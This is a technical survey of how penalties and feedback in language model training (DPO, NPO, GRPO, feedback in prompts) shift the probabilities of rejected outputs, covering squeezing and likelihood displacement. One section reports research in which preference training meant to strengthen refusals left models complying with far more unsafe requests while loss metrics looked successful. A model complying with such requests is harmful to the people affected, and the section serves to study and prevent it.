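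On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, BNF raised the length-corrected score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 33.9% to 54.8%, while DPO raised it to 60.4%. On grade-school mathematics problems, the original model scored 78.5%, the BNF-trained model 77.0% and the DPO-trained model 70.5%. BNF did not show this advantage over DPO in mathematics on the other two models tested. On Mistral-7B, BNF scored 39.7% on the same problems and DPO 42.2%, and on Gemma-2-9B their scores were within a percentage point.

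Mao and colleagues also measured how far each of four methods shifted the log-probabilities of answers that the trained Llama models wrote. BNF shifted them least. SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference model, shifted them most, and it scored lower than BNF on both of those benchmarks. These answers were not rejected outputs, so the comparison is indirect, but it gives no reason to think that the method that shifts probabilities most also improves the model most.

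### Penalties on the model's own new outputs

Gradient ascent, NPO and DPO normally train repeatedly on the same stored texts. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes new responses during training, a program or another model scores them, and the update depends on those scores. Two common methods, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), use an "advantage", a number that is positive if a token or response did better than expected and negative if it did worse.

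GRPO compares several responses to one prompt. It computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from that response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of four responses earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the successful response has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) shows that, in a simplified form of GRPO, the sign of the advantage alone determines whether an update raises or lowers a sampled token's probability. If all four responses fail, every advantage is zero and GRPO penalises none of them.

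Both methods also limit how far they push down a token's probability on each sample. With a typical threshold of 0.2, the penalty on a token switches off once its probability falls below 80% of its value when sampled, which is a rise in loss of 0.22 nats. Training can push the probability down further only if the model produces the token again.

A rejected output from an old dataset may never appear during reinforcement learning. If the loss on it rises anyway, the cause is a change in similar responses or a general drift, because no term in the objective refers to that text.

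### What the penalty contributes to the final answers

A penalty specifies what the model should avoid but not what it should write instead. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* whether penalties nevertheless steer a model towards the answers it gives at the end of training.

The researchers called the finished model's answers to held-out prompts endpoints. For saved copies of the model from earlier in training, they estimated whether one more update would raise or lower the loss on those endpoints. The estimate is the inner product of two gradients, one for the loss on the endpoints and one for the training objective. A positive score means the update would move the model towards its final answers. Because the objective's gradient is the sum of the gradients of its parts, the researchers could score the penalty separately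 from the part that rewards good outputs. They also applied real updates to copies of two models, and the measured changes matched the estimates almost perfectly.

The results differed between methods.

- **NPO.** On the 5% TOFU task with Llama 3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, the penalty had a positive score at every saved point over 70 updates. It moved the models steadily towards their final answers, although no one had specified any. In the 3-billion-parameter model the two gradients became less aligned over time, so this might not last in a longer run.
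- **DPO.** The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on UltraFeedback. With Pythia and new prompts from the same dataset, the preferred outputs did most of the steering and the penalty had no clear effect. On prompts from a different collection of requests for help, both models first moved towards their final answers because of the preferred outputs, while the penalty worked against this. Later the roles reversed, in Qwen's case between steps 120 and 150.
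- **PPO and GRPO.** The penalty pointed away from the final answers throughout, and largely cancelled the effect of the rewarded outputs. This held for PPO with Pythia and Qwen3-1.7B, and for GRPO with three models of up to 9 billion parameters, on function calling, retail customer service and mathematics.

Wang and colleagues suggest that in PPO and GRPO the penalty sustains exploration by keeping the model from settling too early on its currently most likely responses. That is plausible, but the scores don't show that the other responses were better. The difference doesn't seem to come merely from training on the model's own outputs, because Wang and colleagues saw the same reversal when they ran DPO on fresh responses from the model as when they used stored pairs.

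The penalty can be useful even when the score is negative. When the researchers left the penalty out of the early part of DPO training, the models won fewer comparisons against their starting versions, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Leaving out the preferred outputs in the later part also lowered the win rate.

They then tried schedules that move gradually from rewarding preferred outputs to penalising rejected ones. On Qwen3-1.7B, standard DPO had a win rate of 72.1%, while alternative schedules achieved between 83.6% and 87.9%. On Llama3-8B, standard DPO achieved 67.1% and the alternatives between 69.5% and 77.5%. The main schedule for Qwen applied no penalty for the first 100 steps, which seems at odds with the finding that removing it early did harm. Perhaps a model can do without the early penalty as long as it receives a strong one later. The judge's verdicts were not corrected for length,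 so longer answers may account for part of the gain.

All these penalties raise the loss on rejected outputs, but the same push can move a model towards its final answers, away from them, or first in one direction and then the other. A loss curve that rises smoothly throughout DPO training could therefore completely hide a change of direction.

### When training was designed to produce the rise

A rise in loss is stronger evidence that a model has unlearned a pattern if the loss would have been unlikely to rise otherwise. If a developer runs gradient ascent on 1,000 rejected outputs and then scores the same 1,000, the loss will almost certainly be higher, whether the model has learned to avoid the pattern or only those exact strings. The rise therefore confirms only that the training ran. It would be surprising if the loss didn't rise, and that might mean the steps were too small or another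 term in the objective cancelled the penalty.

DPO almost certainly widens the margin between the preferred and rejected outputs in its training pairs. How much of that change comes from each output is harder to predict, and therefore more informative. But DPO directly pushes down the probability of the rejected text, so some rise in the loss on that text is expected whatever else the model has learned.

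The size of a rise is also poor evidence of unlearning, because it depends heavily on the method. Gradient ascent can add 50 nats if it runs for longer. NPO with β = 0.1 has almost stopped raising the loss by the time it has risen that far, and BNF on a single token stops much earlier. A developer who ranked these methods by the loss on their training texts would put gradient ascent first, often when the model was writing gibberish.

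Texts that the objective never included are a fairer test. Welleck and colleagues judged their penalty by counting repetitions in new continuations of unseen passages. A model that had only learned to avoid particular strings would have improved little on that count. Similarly, a 5-nat rise in loss on held-out rejected outputs and their paraphrases, with no change in loss on unrelated text, is better evidence of suppression than a 50-nat rise on the texts penalised in training.

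## Does feedback raise the loss when the objective contains no penalty?

Developers can train a model on feedback without any term that lowers the probability of bad outputs. Most simply, they can fine-tune the model (continue its ordinary training) on the preferred outputs alone. They can also fine-tune it on corrected versions of outputs that people criticised, or on good and bad outputs together with the feedback on each. A rise in the loss on rejected outputs is more informative after this kind of training than after gradient ascent or DPO, because no part of the objective produces it directly. But in the clearest published example, that loss fell.

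### Fine-tuning on preferred outputs alone

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small general-purpose language model, on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of paired answers. They recorded the log-probability of the rejected responses for each batch. Although the model never trained on the rejected responses, they became more probable along with the preferred ones. Both kinds ended up about equally likely, and some rejected responses were more probable than their preferred counterparts.

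Hong and colleagues attribute this to ordinary training rewarding the model for predicting the preferred response without penalizing the rejected one. That is right for whole responses, but the probabilities of all possible tokens at any single position sum to one, so raising the probability of the preferred response's next token lowers the total probability of the alternatives.

This competition affects a rejected response mainly at the point where it departs from the preferred one. After that point, its tokens follow text that isn't in the training data, so their probabilities change only as a side effect of changes to the network's weights. These side effects often make the rejected response more likely, because it usually shares the preferred one's format, subject and tone.

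Suppose a rejected response has 40 tokens and shares its first four with the preferred response. Training halves the probability of the rejected response's fifth token but also makes the model slightly better at predicting assistant-style text.

| Part of the rejected response | Change in loss per token | Total change, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| First 4 tokens, shared with the preferred response | −0.10 | −0.40 |
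| Fifth token, which falls from 0.30 to 0.15 | +0.69 | +0.69 |
| Remaining 35 tokens | −0.10 | −3.50 |
| Whole response | | −3.21 |

The model is now half as likely to make the choice that leads to the rejected response, but the whole response is about 25 times more probable. A researcher who measured only the whole response's probability would miss the halving, which is the only change that reflects the preference.

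Competition between whole responses rarely makes up for this. If a short preferred answer rose from almost zero probability to 0.5, and every other answer shrank in proportion, the loss on each of the others would rise by 0.69 nats. But a 100-token preferred answer might rise from a probability of 10⁻⁴⁴ to 10⁻³⁰. That would multiply its probability by 10¹⁴ while barely lowering the probabilities of the other answers.

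The researchers then repeated the experiment with the same model and data but added a penalty. Their method, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), adds a term to ordinary fine-tuning that increases the odds of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The preferred responses gained about as much probability as before, but this time the rejected ones became less likely. This is good evidence that, in this setting, the rise in loss came from the penalty, not from imitating the preferred responses.

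The result may not extend to other models. OPT-350M had a lot to learn about the form of a dialogue, so it probably improved a lot at predicting dialogue in general. A model that already writes like an assistant would improve less, and its loss on rejected outputs might fall only slightly or even rise. The curves also cover only the preferred and rejected responses. Answers to the same prompts that nobody had judged would give a useful baseline. If the loss fell by 5 nats on those answers and by only 3 on the rejected ones, training would have made the rejected outputs less likely relative to similar text, even though it had made them more likely in absolute terms.

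### Training on improved outputs

A corrected version of a rejected output seems a better training text, because it differs from the original in the feature that someone criticised. Scheurer and colleagues collected their comments on summaries for a method based on this idea, imitation learning from language feedback. In the final step, they fine-tune GPT-3 on the selected rewrites, without the original summaries or the comments.

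The researchers did compute losses, but for other purposes. They measured GPT-3's loss on 1,000 summaries of each kind before fine-tuning. They also fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-3 on each kind. To estimate how far each copy had moved from the original, they calculated the average rise in loss on 64-token texts that the original had written without a prompt.

| Summaries | GPT-3's loss on them before fine-tuning | Rise in loss on GPT-3's own unprompted text after fine-tuning on them |
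|---|---|---|
| Initial, before criticism | 1.19 | 0.43 |
| Rewritten using the comment | 1.37 | 0.60 |
| Written by people | 1.61 | 0.12 |

The first column shows that, before fine-tuning, GPT-3 gave the criticised summaries a higher probability than the improved ones. The difference was 0.18 nats per token, assuming the figures are averages per token, as their size suggests. The last column gives an idea of general drift, since it shows that fine-tuning on rewritten summaries raised the loss by 0.60 nats on text unrelated to the criticism. A rise of that size on the criticised summaries would therefore be weak evidence that the criticism had caused it. The estimates have standard errors of about 0.1, so the difference between 0.43 and 0.60 is uncertain.

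After fine-tuning, Scheurer and colleagues measured each model's loss on new texts of the kind it was trained on. The model trained on rewritten summaries had a lower loss on new rewritten summaries than the model trained on human summaries had on new human summaries. They use this to explain why the first model learned its task better. The comparison does not test unlearning, which would require measuring the first model's loss on the original summaries that were criticised and rewritten.

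There are two reasons to expect that loss to fall. First, about 77% of the comments concerned coverage, usually an important point that the summary had left out. A rewrite can add the missing point and keep most of the original wording, so training on it would also make much of the original summary more likely. Second, crowd workers found that the selected rewrites addressed the comment's most important point 57.4% of the time, so the model was often learning to imitate a text with much the same fault as the original.

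A fall in loss wouldn't necessarily mean that the training had failed. In an earlier and smaller study, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on only 100 summaries. One copy trained on the rewritten versions and another on the initial summaries themselves, which is bound to lower the loss on text of the kind people had criticised. Evaluators compared the results with summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts:

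- GPT-3 without fine-tuning won 19% of the comparisons.
- The copy trained on the initial summaries won 44%.
- The copy trained on the rewritten summaries won 51%.

Training on the initial summaries, the ones that had been criticised, more than doubled the win rate, because InstructGPT, a better model than GPT-3, had written them, and even its flawed summaries were better than GPT-3's own. Training on the rewritten summaries instead added a further 7 points, although each win rate has a standard error of about 4 or 5 points. In the larger study, which used 5,000 examples and compared the outputs with much stronger human summaries, the win rates were 27.3% for training on the initial summaries and 31.3% for training on the rewritten ones. The loss on the initial summaries would probably have fallen under both kinds of training, so a developer could not have used its direction to tell which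 one made better use of the feedback.

### Training with the feedback in the prompt

Developers can also leave the feedback in the training text. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of learning from verbal feedback, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) call this feedback-conditioned modelling. In the version they define, the model is given the input and a critique of an initial response and, as in the summary experiments, learns to write an improved version of that response.

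Several well-known methods also use the rejected outputs as training targets. The model learns to produce good outputs after favourable feedback and bad outputs after unfavourable feedback. After training, developers put favourable feedback in every prompt.

- **Quark**, the method with which Lu and colleagues reduced toxicity in GPT-2, sorts the model's own samples by score and puts a special token for the score band in front of each one. The model then generates with the token for the best band.
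- **Chain of Hindsight**, from Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), places a good and a bad output in one sequence, each with a phrase that describes its quality. The model can therefore see one output while it learns to predict the other.
- **ALT**, from Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), resembles Quark but replaces the special tokens with feedback in words.
- **The feedback-conditional policy**, from Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), first learns from pairs of responses and written feedback. It then generates new responses under favourable feedback and learns from the comments on those.

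Ordinary training lowers the loss on its targets, so these methods directly make each bad output more likely in at least one setting. A single loss figure for the bad outputs is therefore ambiguous, and a researcher needs to measure the loss separately with favourable feedback in the prompt, with unfavourable feedback and with no feedback.

What these losses should be follows from Bayes' rule. For a prompt *x*, an output *y* and feedback *f*, a model that has learned the training data perfectly gives

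p(y | x, f) = p(y | x) × P(f | x, y) / P(f | x).

Here p(y | x) is how often output y occurs in the training data for prompt x, P(f | x, y) is how often y receives feedback f, and P(f | x) is how often outputs to x receive f overall. Feedback f makes y more likely if y receives f more often than the average output to x does.

Suppose the reference model wrote the training outputs and gives a certain bad answer with probability 0.02. Annotators approve of half of all answers to the prompt, but only 10% of annotators would approve of this one.

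| Feedback in the prompt | Probability of the bad answer | Change in loss from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.02 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.004 | +1.61 nats |
| Unfavourable | 0.02 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.036 | −0.59 nats |
| None | 0.02 | 0 |

If the method succeeds, the loss should therefore rise with favourable feedback and fall with unfavourable feedback. The prediction for a prompt without feedback is weaker, because the table assumes that the model treats missing feedback as an average of the two cases. That is reasonable if some training prompts had no feedback. If they all had feedback, the training doesn't determine what the model does without it.

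If the loss falls by the same amount in all three conditions, the model has learned to imitate the training outputs and ignores the feedback. If the loss falls with unfavourable feedback but stays the same with favourable feedback, the model has learned to make the mistake on request but has not learned to avoid it otherwise.

When bad outputs are rare, the loss on them can fall a lot in prompts with unfavourable feedback. If annotators object to half of the answers, the loss on an answer that they always reject falls by at most 0.69 nats. If they object to only 5%, it can fall by 3 nats, because the answer then belongs to a much smaller group of outputs that receive unfavourable feedback. A developer who measured the loss only with unfavourable feedback would conclude that feedback training had made the model twenty times more likely to misbehave. That is correct for those prompts, but ordinary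 users never see them.

The baseline is harder to choose here than in the earlier examples. Comparing the two models on identical prompts isolates the effect of training, but the reference model was not trained on special tokens such as Quark's. To measure how the system has changed for users, it makes more sense to compare the trained model with favourable feedback in the prompt to the reference model with the plain prompt.

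The main results for all four methods come from text that the trained model generated. Lu and colleagues measured toxicity, Liu and colleagues measured the quality of summaries and dialogue, and Abadal Lloret and colleagues measured both toxicity and quality. Luo and colleagues mostly measured how often the model answered reasoning problems correctly. These results measure behaviour directly, and they are the right place to start for a developer who wants a better system. But they mainly cover generation under favourable feedback. They do not show whether the bad outputs became more or less likely in the other two conditions, or whether rewording the prompt would make the model produce them again.

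### Does training on bad outputs make them more likely?

Xu, Cai and colleagues (2023) object in *Reasons to Reject?* that training a model to write bad outputs after unfavourable feedback may make it more likely to write them in general.

The arithmetic above shows that the loss can fall when a weaker model wrote the training outputs. Suppose that model gave the bad answer at a rate of 0.02, ten times the reference model's 0.002. With the same annotators and perfect learning, the probability after favourable feedback would again be 0.004. That is far below the rate in the training data but twice the reference model's rate, so the loss would be 0.69 nats lower in the condition that should protect users. The risk is greater if the model hasn't fully learned what the feedback means. It is smallest when the outputs come from the reference model, as they do at the start of Quark.

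The proposed remedy, contrastive unlikelihood training, looks for the tokens that caused the criticism. The model processes a rejected response twice, once with the true judgement in the prompt and once with a false one that calls the response satisfactory. If a token is much more probable under the true judgement, it is probably part of the fault.

Suppose a response gives the wrong year for an event, and the judgement points this out. The model might assign the wrong year a probability of 0.6 after the true judgement and 0.2 after the false praise, while the words around it have about the same probability either way. Only the year would exceed the threshold. Training then applies the unlikelihood penalty to that token after the false praise and treats the rest of the response as ordinary text to imitate.

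This has an advantage over penalties on whole responses, because most of the words in a bad answer are harmless. The objective now contains a penalty, so the loss on the flagged tokens is expected to rise. A fall in the loss on the whole response would not necessarily mean the method had failed, since it deliberately teaches the model to predict everything except the fault. A researcher would therefore have to score the flagged and unflagged tokens separately.

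The method also depends on the model's ability to connect a judgement with the words it applies to. This is easy for a wrong year but harder for an omission, because no token in the response is wrong. Most of the criticism in the summary experiments was about omissions.

Repeated rounds of feedback with the method raised Llama 2 Chat 13B's score on AlpacaEval from about 81% to more than 91%. The score is the share of answers that a judge model prefers to those of an older OpenAI model. A gain of that size shows that the feedback was useful, but it doesn't test the objection, because AlpacaEval measures overall quality, which could have improved for many reasons, including a change in style.

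A direct test would train two models on the same judgements, one with the token penalty and one without, and measure their loss on held-out rejected responses after favourable feedback. The objection would be correct if the model trained without the penalty had a lower loss than the reference model. The remedy would have worked if the model trained with the penalty did not.

### When the feedback is only in the prompt

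A model can also receive feedback without any training. When an AI agent calls a software tool and the call fails, the program that runs the agent usually adds the failed call and the error message to the model's next input. This changes the model's predictions but not its weights. One would expect the failed call to become less probable.

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) found the opposite in six small chat models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. He built a simulated office with twelve tools for tasks such as finding a contact or creating a calendar event. He created failed calls by introducing errors into correct ones, such as a missing required argument or a date in the wrong format. He then scored each failed call twice with the same model, once before the attempt and once after the program had recorded the call and its error message.

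The loss on the failed call fell by 17.38 nats on average, or about 1.03 nats per token. It fell in all six models, and on at least 90% of the test cases in each. Part of the fall might reflect a general shift towards tool calls of that kind. But the loss on the correct call fell by only 4.30 nats, so the margin between the two calls moved about 13 nats in favour of the failed one.

Gumaan separated two possible causes by changing the message after the failed call. In one version, the program acknowledged the call without revealing whether it had worked. The difference between this version and the original prompt shows the effect of including the call, and the difference between this version and the one with the real error message shows the added effect of reporting the failure.

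| Step | Average fall in loss on the failed call |
|---|---|
| The call appears in the prompt with a neutral acknowledgement | about 14.5 nats |
| An error message replaces the acknowledgement | about 2.8 nats |

About 83% of the effect came from the presence of the call itself. Language models tend strongly to copy earlier parts of a text when continuing it, and here copying had a much larger effect than the information in the error message. On average, the message made the failed call slightly more likely, perhaps because it often repeated the name of the tool or the faulty argument. Most of the models gave the failed call a lower probability after a false report of success than after the true report of failure.

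The same thing happened when three of the models had to repair faulty Python programs. The loss on the faulty program fell by 73.55 nats on average, again about one nat per token. Here the error message did reduce the probability of the faulty program a little, so the models could make some use of it, but the effect was very small compared with that of copying.

A fall of 17 nats makes a call tens of millions of times more probable, but the call may still be unlikely. When the models always chose the most probable next token, they produced an exact copy of the failed call in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it. Nearly all of these copies came from the three SmolLM2 models. Qwen3-0.6B never repeated a failed call exactly, although its loss had fallen by 21.5 nats.

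The effect was weaker in the larger model of each family, and even the largest of these models is very small by current standards. A line fitted to the six results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time puts that point between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan rightly warns against treating this extrapolation as a prediction.

### Why the result differs in games

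The failed calls in that study were artificial. The models would rarely have made those mistakes, so the probability of the calls had little room to fall and a lot of room to rise. A follow-up, *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026), shows that this matters a lot.

The follow-up used eight models and three games: Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Connect Four and Othello. A move failed if it was illegal. In Sokoban and Connect Four, a legal move also failed if it made the puzzle unsolvable or lost the game. As before, most of the failed moves were altered versions of correct ones, and some were random. After the program recorded a failure, the average loss on the failed move fell by 1.38 nats per token, and copying again accounted for almost all of the drop.

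The results behind this average varied by type of move and by model. Illegal moves became clearly more probable, with their loss falling by 1.61 nats per token. The loss on losing moves fell by 0.39 nats, too little to distinguish from zero. Only four of the eight models showed a clear effect in the expected direction, and in Llama-3.2-1B the failed moves became less probable.

Gumaan also tested mistakes that the models were likely to make. For each position, he took the failing move that the model ranked highest, if it was among the model's top three moves. The loss on these moves rose by 1.34 nats per token after the failure. Feedback therefore made the models' likely mistakes less probable, although it made very unlikely ones more probable.

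An analysis of all the moves suggests why. Including a move in the prompt as a failure shifted its probability towards a middling value, whether it had started high or low. If two moves differed by 5 nats per token beforehand, they differed by only about 0.9 nats per token afterwards.

| Probability before the attempt | Change in loss per token | Share repeated exactly, before → after |
|---|---|---|
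| Below 1% | −2.62 nats | 0% → 22% |
| Above 30% | +1.68 nats | 91% → 38% |

Some of this is a statistical artefact. Any change to the prompt unrelated to the move would weaken the correlation between the move's old and new probabilities, and extreme values would tend to become less extreme. To check this, Gumaan replaced the move in the record with a description of what had gone wrong. The models then kept about three quarters of their original preferences between moves, compared with less than a fifth when the record contained the move itself. Most of the levelling therefore came from the written move.

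The same caution applies to any test of feedback on rejected outputs that the model would be unlikely to generate itself. Showing the model these outputs could lower its loss on them regardless of the feedback. With the model's own outputs, the same procedure could raise the loss even if the model learned nothing from the criticism.

The follow-up also traced the effect through the training of OLMo 2 1B, whose developers published a copy of the model after every stage. Before any training as an assistant, the loss on failed moves fell by 0.52 nats per token. Fine-tuning on example answers made little clear difference. Training with DPO removed most of the effect, leaving a fall of 0.12 nats per token that was indistinguishable from zero. DPO greatly weakened the copying, but it didn't make the model better at using the news of a failure. After DPO, the failure message raised the log-probability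 of the failed move by 0.35 nats per token compared with a neutral acknowledgement. Results from one small model are not enough to tell whether this comes from DPO as a method or from the particular preferences in its training data.

After feedback-conditioned training, a low loss on an unwanted output may only mean that the model can copy it, if the test prompt contains the words being scored. An unfavourable comment often quotes the passage it criticises, and Chain of Hindsight can put a whole rejected output in the prompt. In the game experiments, quoting the failed move in the error message raised its log-probability by a further 0.78 nats, and recording the failure twice raised it by 1.68. Researchers can avoid this problem by using feedback that describes the fault without repeating the text, or by comparing the loss with the loss after the same quotation and a neutral remark.

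## When unwanted outputs become less likely, which outputs become more likely?

The probabilities that a model assigns to all possible responses to a prompt sum to one. If training makes an unwanted response less likely, others have to become more likely. Those others may be better answers, different mistakes or gibberish, and the loss on the unwanted response can be the same in every case.

Suppose a model has to complete "The capital of Australia is" with a single token. It gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6, "Melbourne" 0.3 and "Canberra", the correct answer, 0.1. A developer penalises "Sydney" by gradient ascent, with a step size of 1 on the logits. The first step lowers the logit of "Sydney" by 0.4 and raises those of "Melbourne" and "Canberra" by their own probabilities, 0.3 and 0.1.

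| Steps | Sydney | Melbourne | Canberra | Loss on "Sydney", in nats | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 88% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 2.61 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 6.11 | 98% |

About seven eighths of the probability that "Sydney" loses in the first step goes to "Melbourne". After five steps, the loss on "Sydney" has risen by 5.6 nats, but a wrong answer is more likely than before training. A researcher who measured only the loss on "Sydney" would conclude that unlearning had clearly succeeded.

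### Why the model's top choice gains most

"Canberra" gains a little at first and then loses more than it gained. The gradient explains why. For small steps, a token other than the penalised one becomes more likely only if its probability is greater than

S − p,

where S is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities and *p* is the probability of the penalised token. At the start this threshold is 0.46 − 0.6, which is negative, so both of the other tokens gain. Before the third step it is about 0.25. "Canberra" is then at 0.13, so it loses probability, and "Melbourne" takes everything.

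The threshold is highest when the penalised token was already improbable. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Canada and assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "Toronto", 0.3 to "Ottawa" and 0.1 to "Montreal", and the developer penalises "Montreal". The threshold is 0.36, so one step of size 1 lowers "Ottawa", the correct answer, from 0.30 to 0.26 and raises "Toronto" from 0.60 to 0.71.

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls this the squeezing effect and proves it for multi-class logistic regression, a simple classifier that also ends in a softmax. The effect is worse when the model gives one token a very high probability, because S is then close to one. For example, if the top token has a probability of 0.9 and the penalised token 0.001, the threshold is about 0.81, and every token except the top one loses probability.

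Stored preference data often creates these conditions, because other models or people wrote the responses and the model being trained assigns them low probability. Ren and Sutherland trained six small models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, on two public preference datasets. During DPO, every type of response they tracked became less probable, including the preferred responses and paraphrases of both preferred and rejected responses.

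To find which outputs had gained probability, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the model's top choice for each next token in the preferred responses. The average total per response rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, or passes through the training data. This total measures how concentrated the model's predictions have become. It is not the log-probability of any actual text, since the top choices are not always the tokens that follow in the response. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

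Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, looked for the same effect in whole answers. They sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from a model with half a billion parameters. They used five correct answers as preferred outputs and five incorrect ones as rejected outputs, and left the model's most probable answer out of both groups. DPO made the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as intended, but it also made the left-out answer more likely.

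The threshold suggests an odd remedy, making the rejected outputs more probable before penalising them. Ren and Sutherland tried this by fine-tuning a model on both the preferred and the rejected responses, then running DPO as usual. They compared its answers with those of a model fine-tuned only on the preferred responses before DPO.

| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, ChatGPT as judge | Win rate, Claude as judge |
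|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The model starts slightly worse because it was trained to write rejected responses, but it ends up better. The two judges differ considerably on how much better it ends up.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* attributes squeezing to DPO's penalty on "easy negatives", which are rejected texts the model already finds improbable, rather than to an inherent flaw of preference training. If that is right, a penalty that shrinks as a text becomes less probable should largely avoid squeezing.

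### Likelihood displacement

Unlike gradient ascent, DPO is also meant to raise the probability of a preferred output, but that output often doesn't gain the probability that the rejected one loses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred outputs while the training loss goes down. They call it benign if the outputs that become more likely are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if those outputs are much worse.

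Earlier explanations attributed the fall in the preferred answer's probability to long responses, large datasets or limited model capacity. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. The model had to answer whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. They repeated each experiment with ten different prompts and recorded the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability.

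| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred answer | Notable answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" and other spellings of it |

The last row has the largest fall but is benign, because the model's answer still expresses agreement with the statement and only the spelling changes. In the other rows, some of the probability went to answers with the opposite meaning, and some went to spelling variants of the preferred answer.

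#### How similar answers cause it

To compute its logits, a language model first turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden vector. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, and the token's logit is the inner product of that vector and the hidden vector, found by multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. When DPO trains on a pair of one-token answers, it moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

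Suppose these vectors have only two coordinates, one for how negative a word is and one for how plain it is. "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (3, 0) and "Yes" is (−2, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction (−1, 1). The inner products with that direction are −1 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +3 for "Yes". The margin between "No" and "Never" widens, as DPO requires, but "Yes" gains most because "Never" is more negative than "No", so moving the hidden vector away from "Never" also moves it towards agreement.

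If "No", "Never" and "Yes" start with probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, moving half a unit in that direction changes them to 0.53, 0.01 and 0.46. The loss on the rejected word, "Never", rises by 1.5 nats.

For longer responses, the hidden vectors at each position matter as well. Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

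CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖².

H⁺ is the sum of the hidden vectors along the preferred response, H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected response, and the angle brackets denote the inner product. A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. The derivation assumes that training can adjust the hidden vectors freely, which real training cannot do.

The researchers therefore tested the score on real data. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score and trained three models on separate sets of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. Preferred responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores, and they became more likely in the set with the lowest scores. A simpler measure, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict the displacement.

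#### The effect on refusals

Displacement matters most when a developer wants the model to keep giving a certain type of answer. Razin and colleagues tried to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse more unsafe requests. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model itself, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and if both responses were of the same type, a second model chose between them.

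Both models already refused most of the requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts both the preferred and the rejected response were refusals. DPO then taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on held-out prompts. The preferred responses lost probability while the margin between preferred and rejected responses grew, so the rejected ones must have lost even more. Training had succeeded as measured by loss on the non-preferred outputs, but the models complied with many more unsafe requests.

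Pairs of two refusals had higher CHES scores than pairs of one refusal and one harmful answer. As a remedy, the researchers filtered the data by a version of the score that corrects for length. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more.

They compared the filter with a common alternative, which adds ordinary training on the preferred responses to the DPO objective. The alternative also prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rates more. The filter's drawback is that it discards at least 85% of the data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, propose a way to keep using pairs whose responses are hard for the model to distinguish. Their method makes small random changes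 to the weights and checks whether each one makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It combines these yes-or-no results into an update direction, without minimising a DPO-style loss on those pairs. They report better win rates than existing methods on models from five families, and changes in likelihood consistent with less displacement.

These findings come from models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the refusal experiment is a difficult case. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, so displacement in that setting may usually be harmless.

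### Remedies that change the objective

Filtering does not change the training objective, but several other proposals modify it so that a model cannot reduce its training loss just by making the rejected output less likely.

*Rethinking DPO* proposes replacing the rejected output's probability in the DPO loss with a blend of its probabilities under the current model and the reference model. With equal weights, the blend is always at least half the reference probability. Lowering the rejected output's probability can therefore add at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the margin in the objective. Any further increase in the margin has to come from raising the preferred output's probability. As long as the loss on a single pair keeps falling, the preferred output's probability cannot drop below half its initial value.

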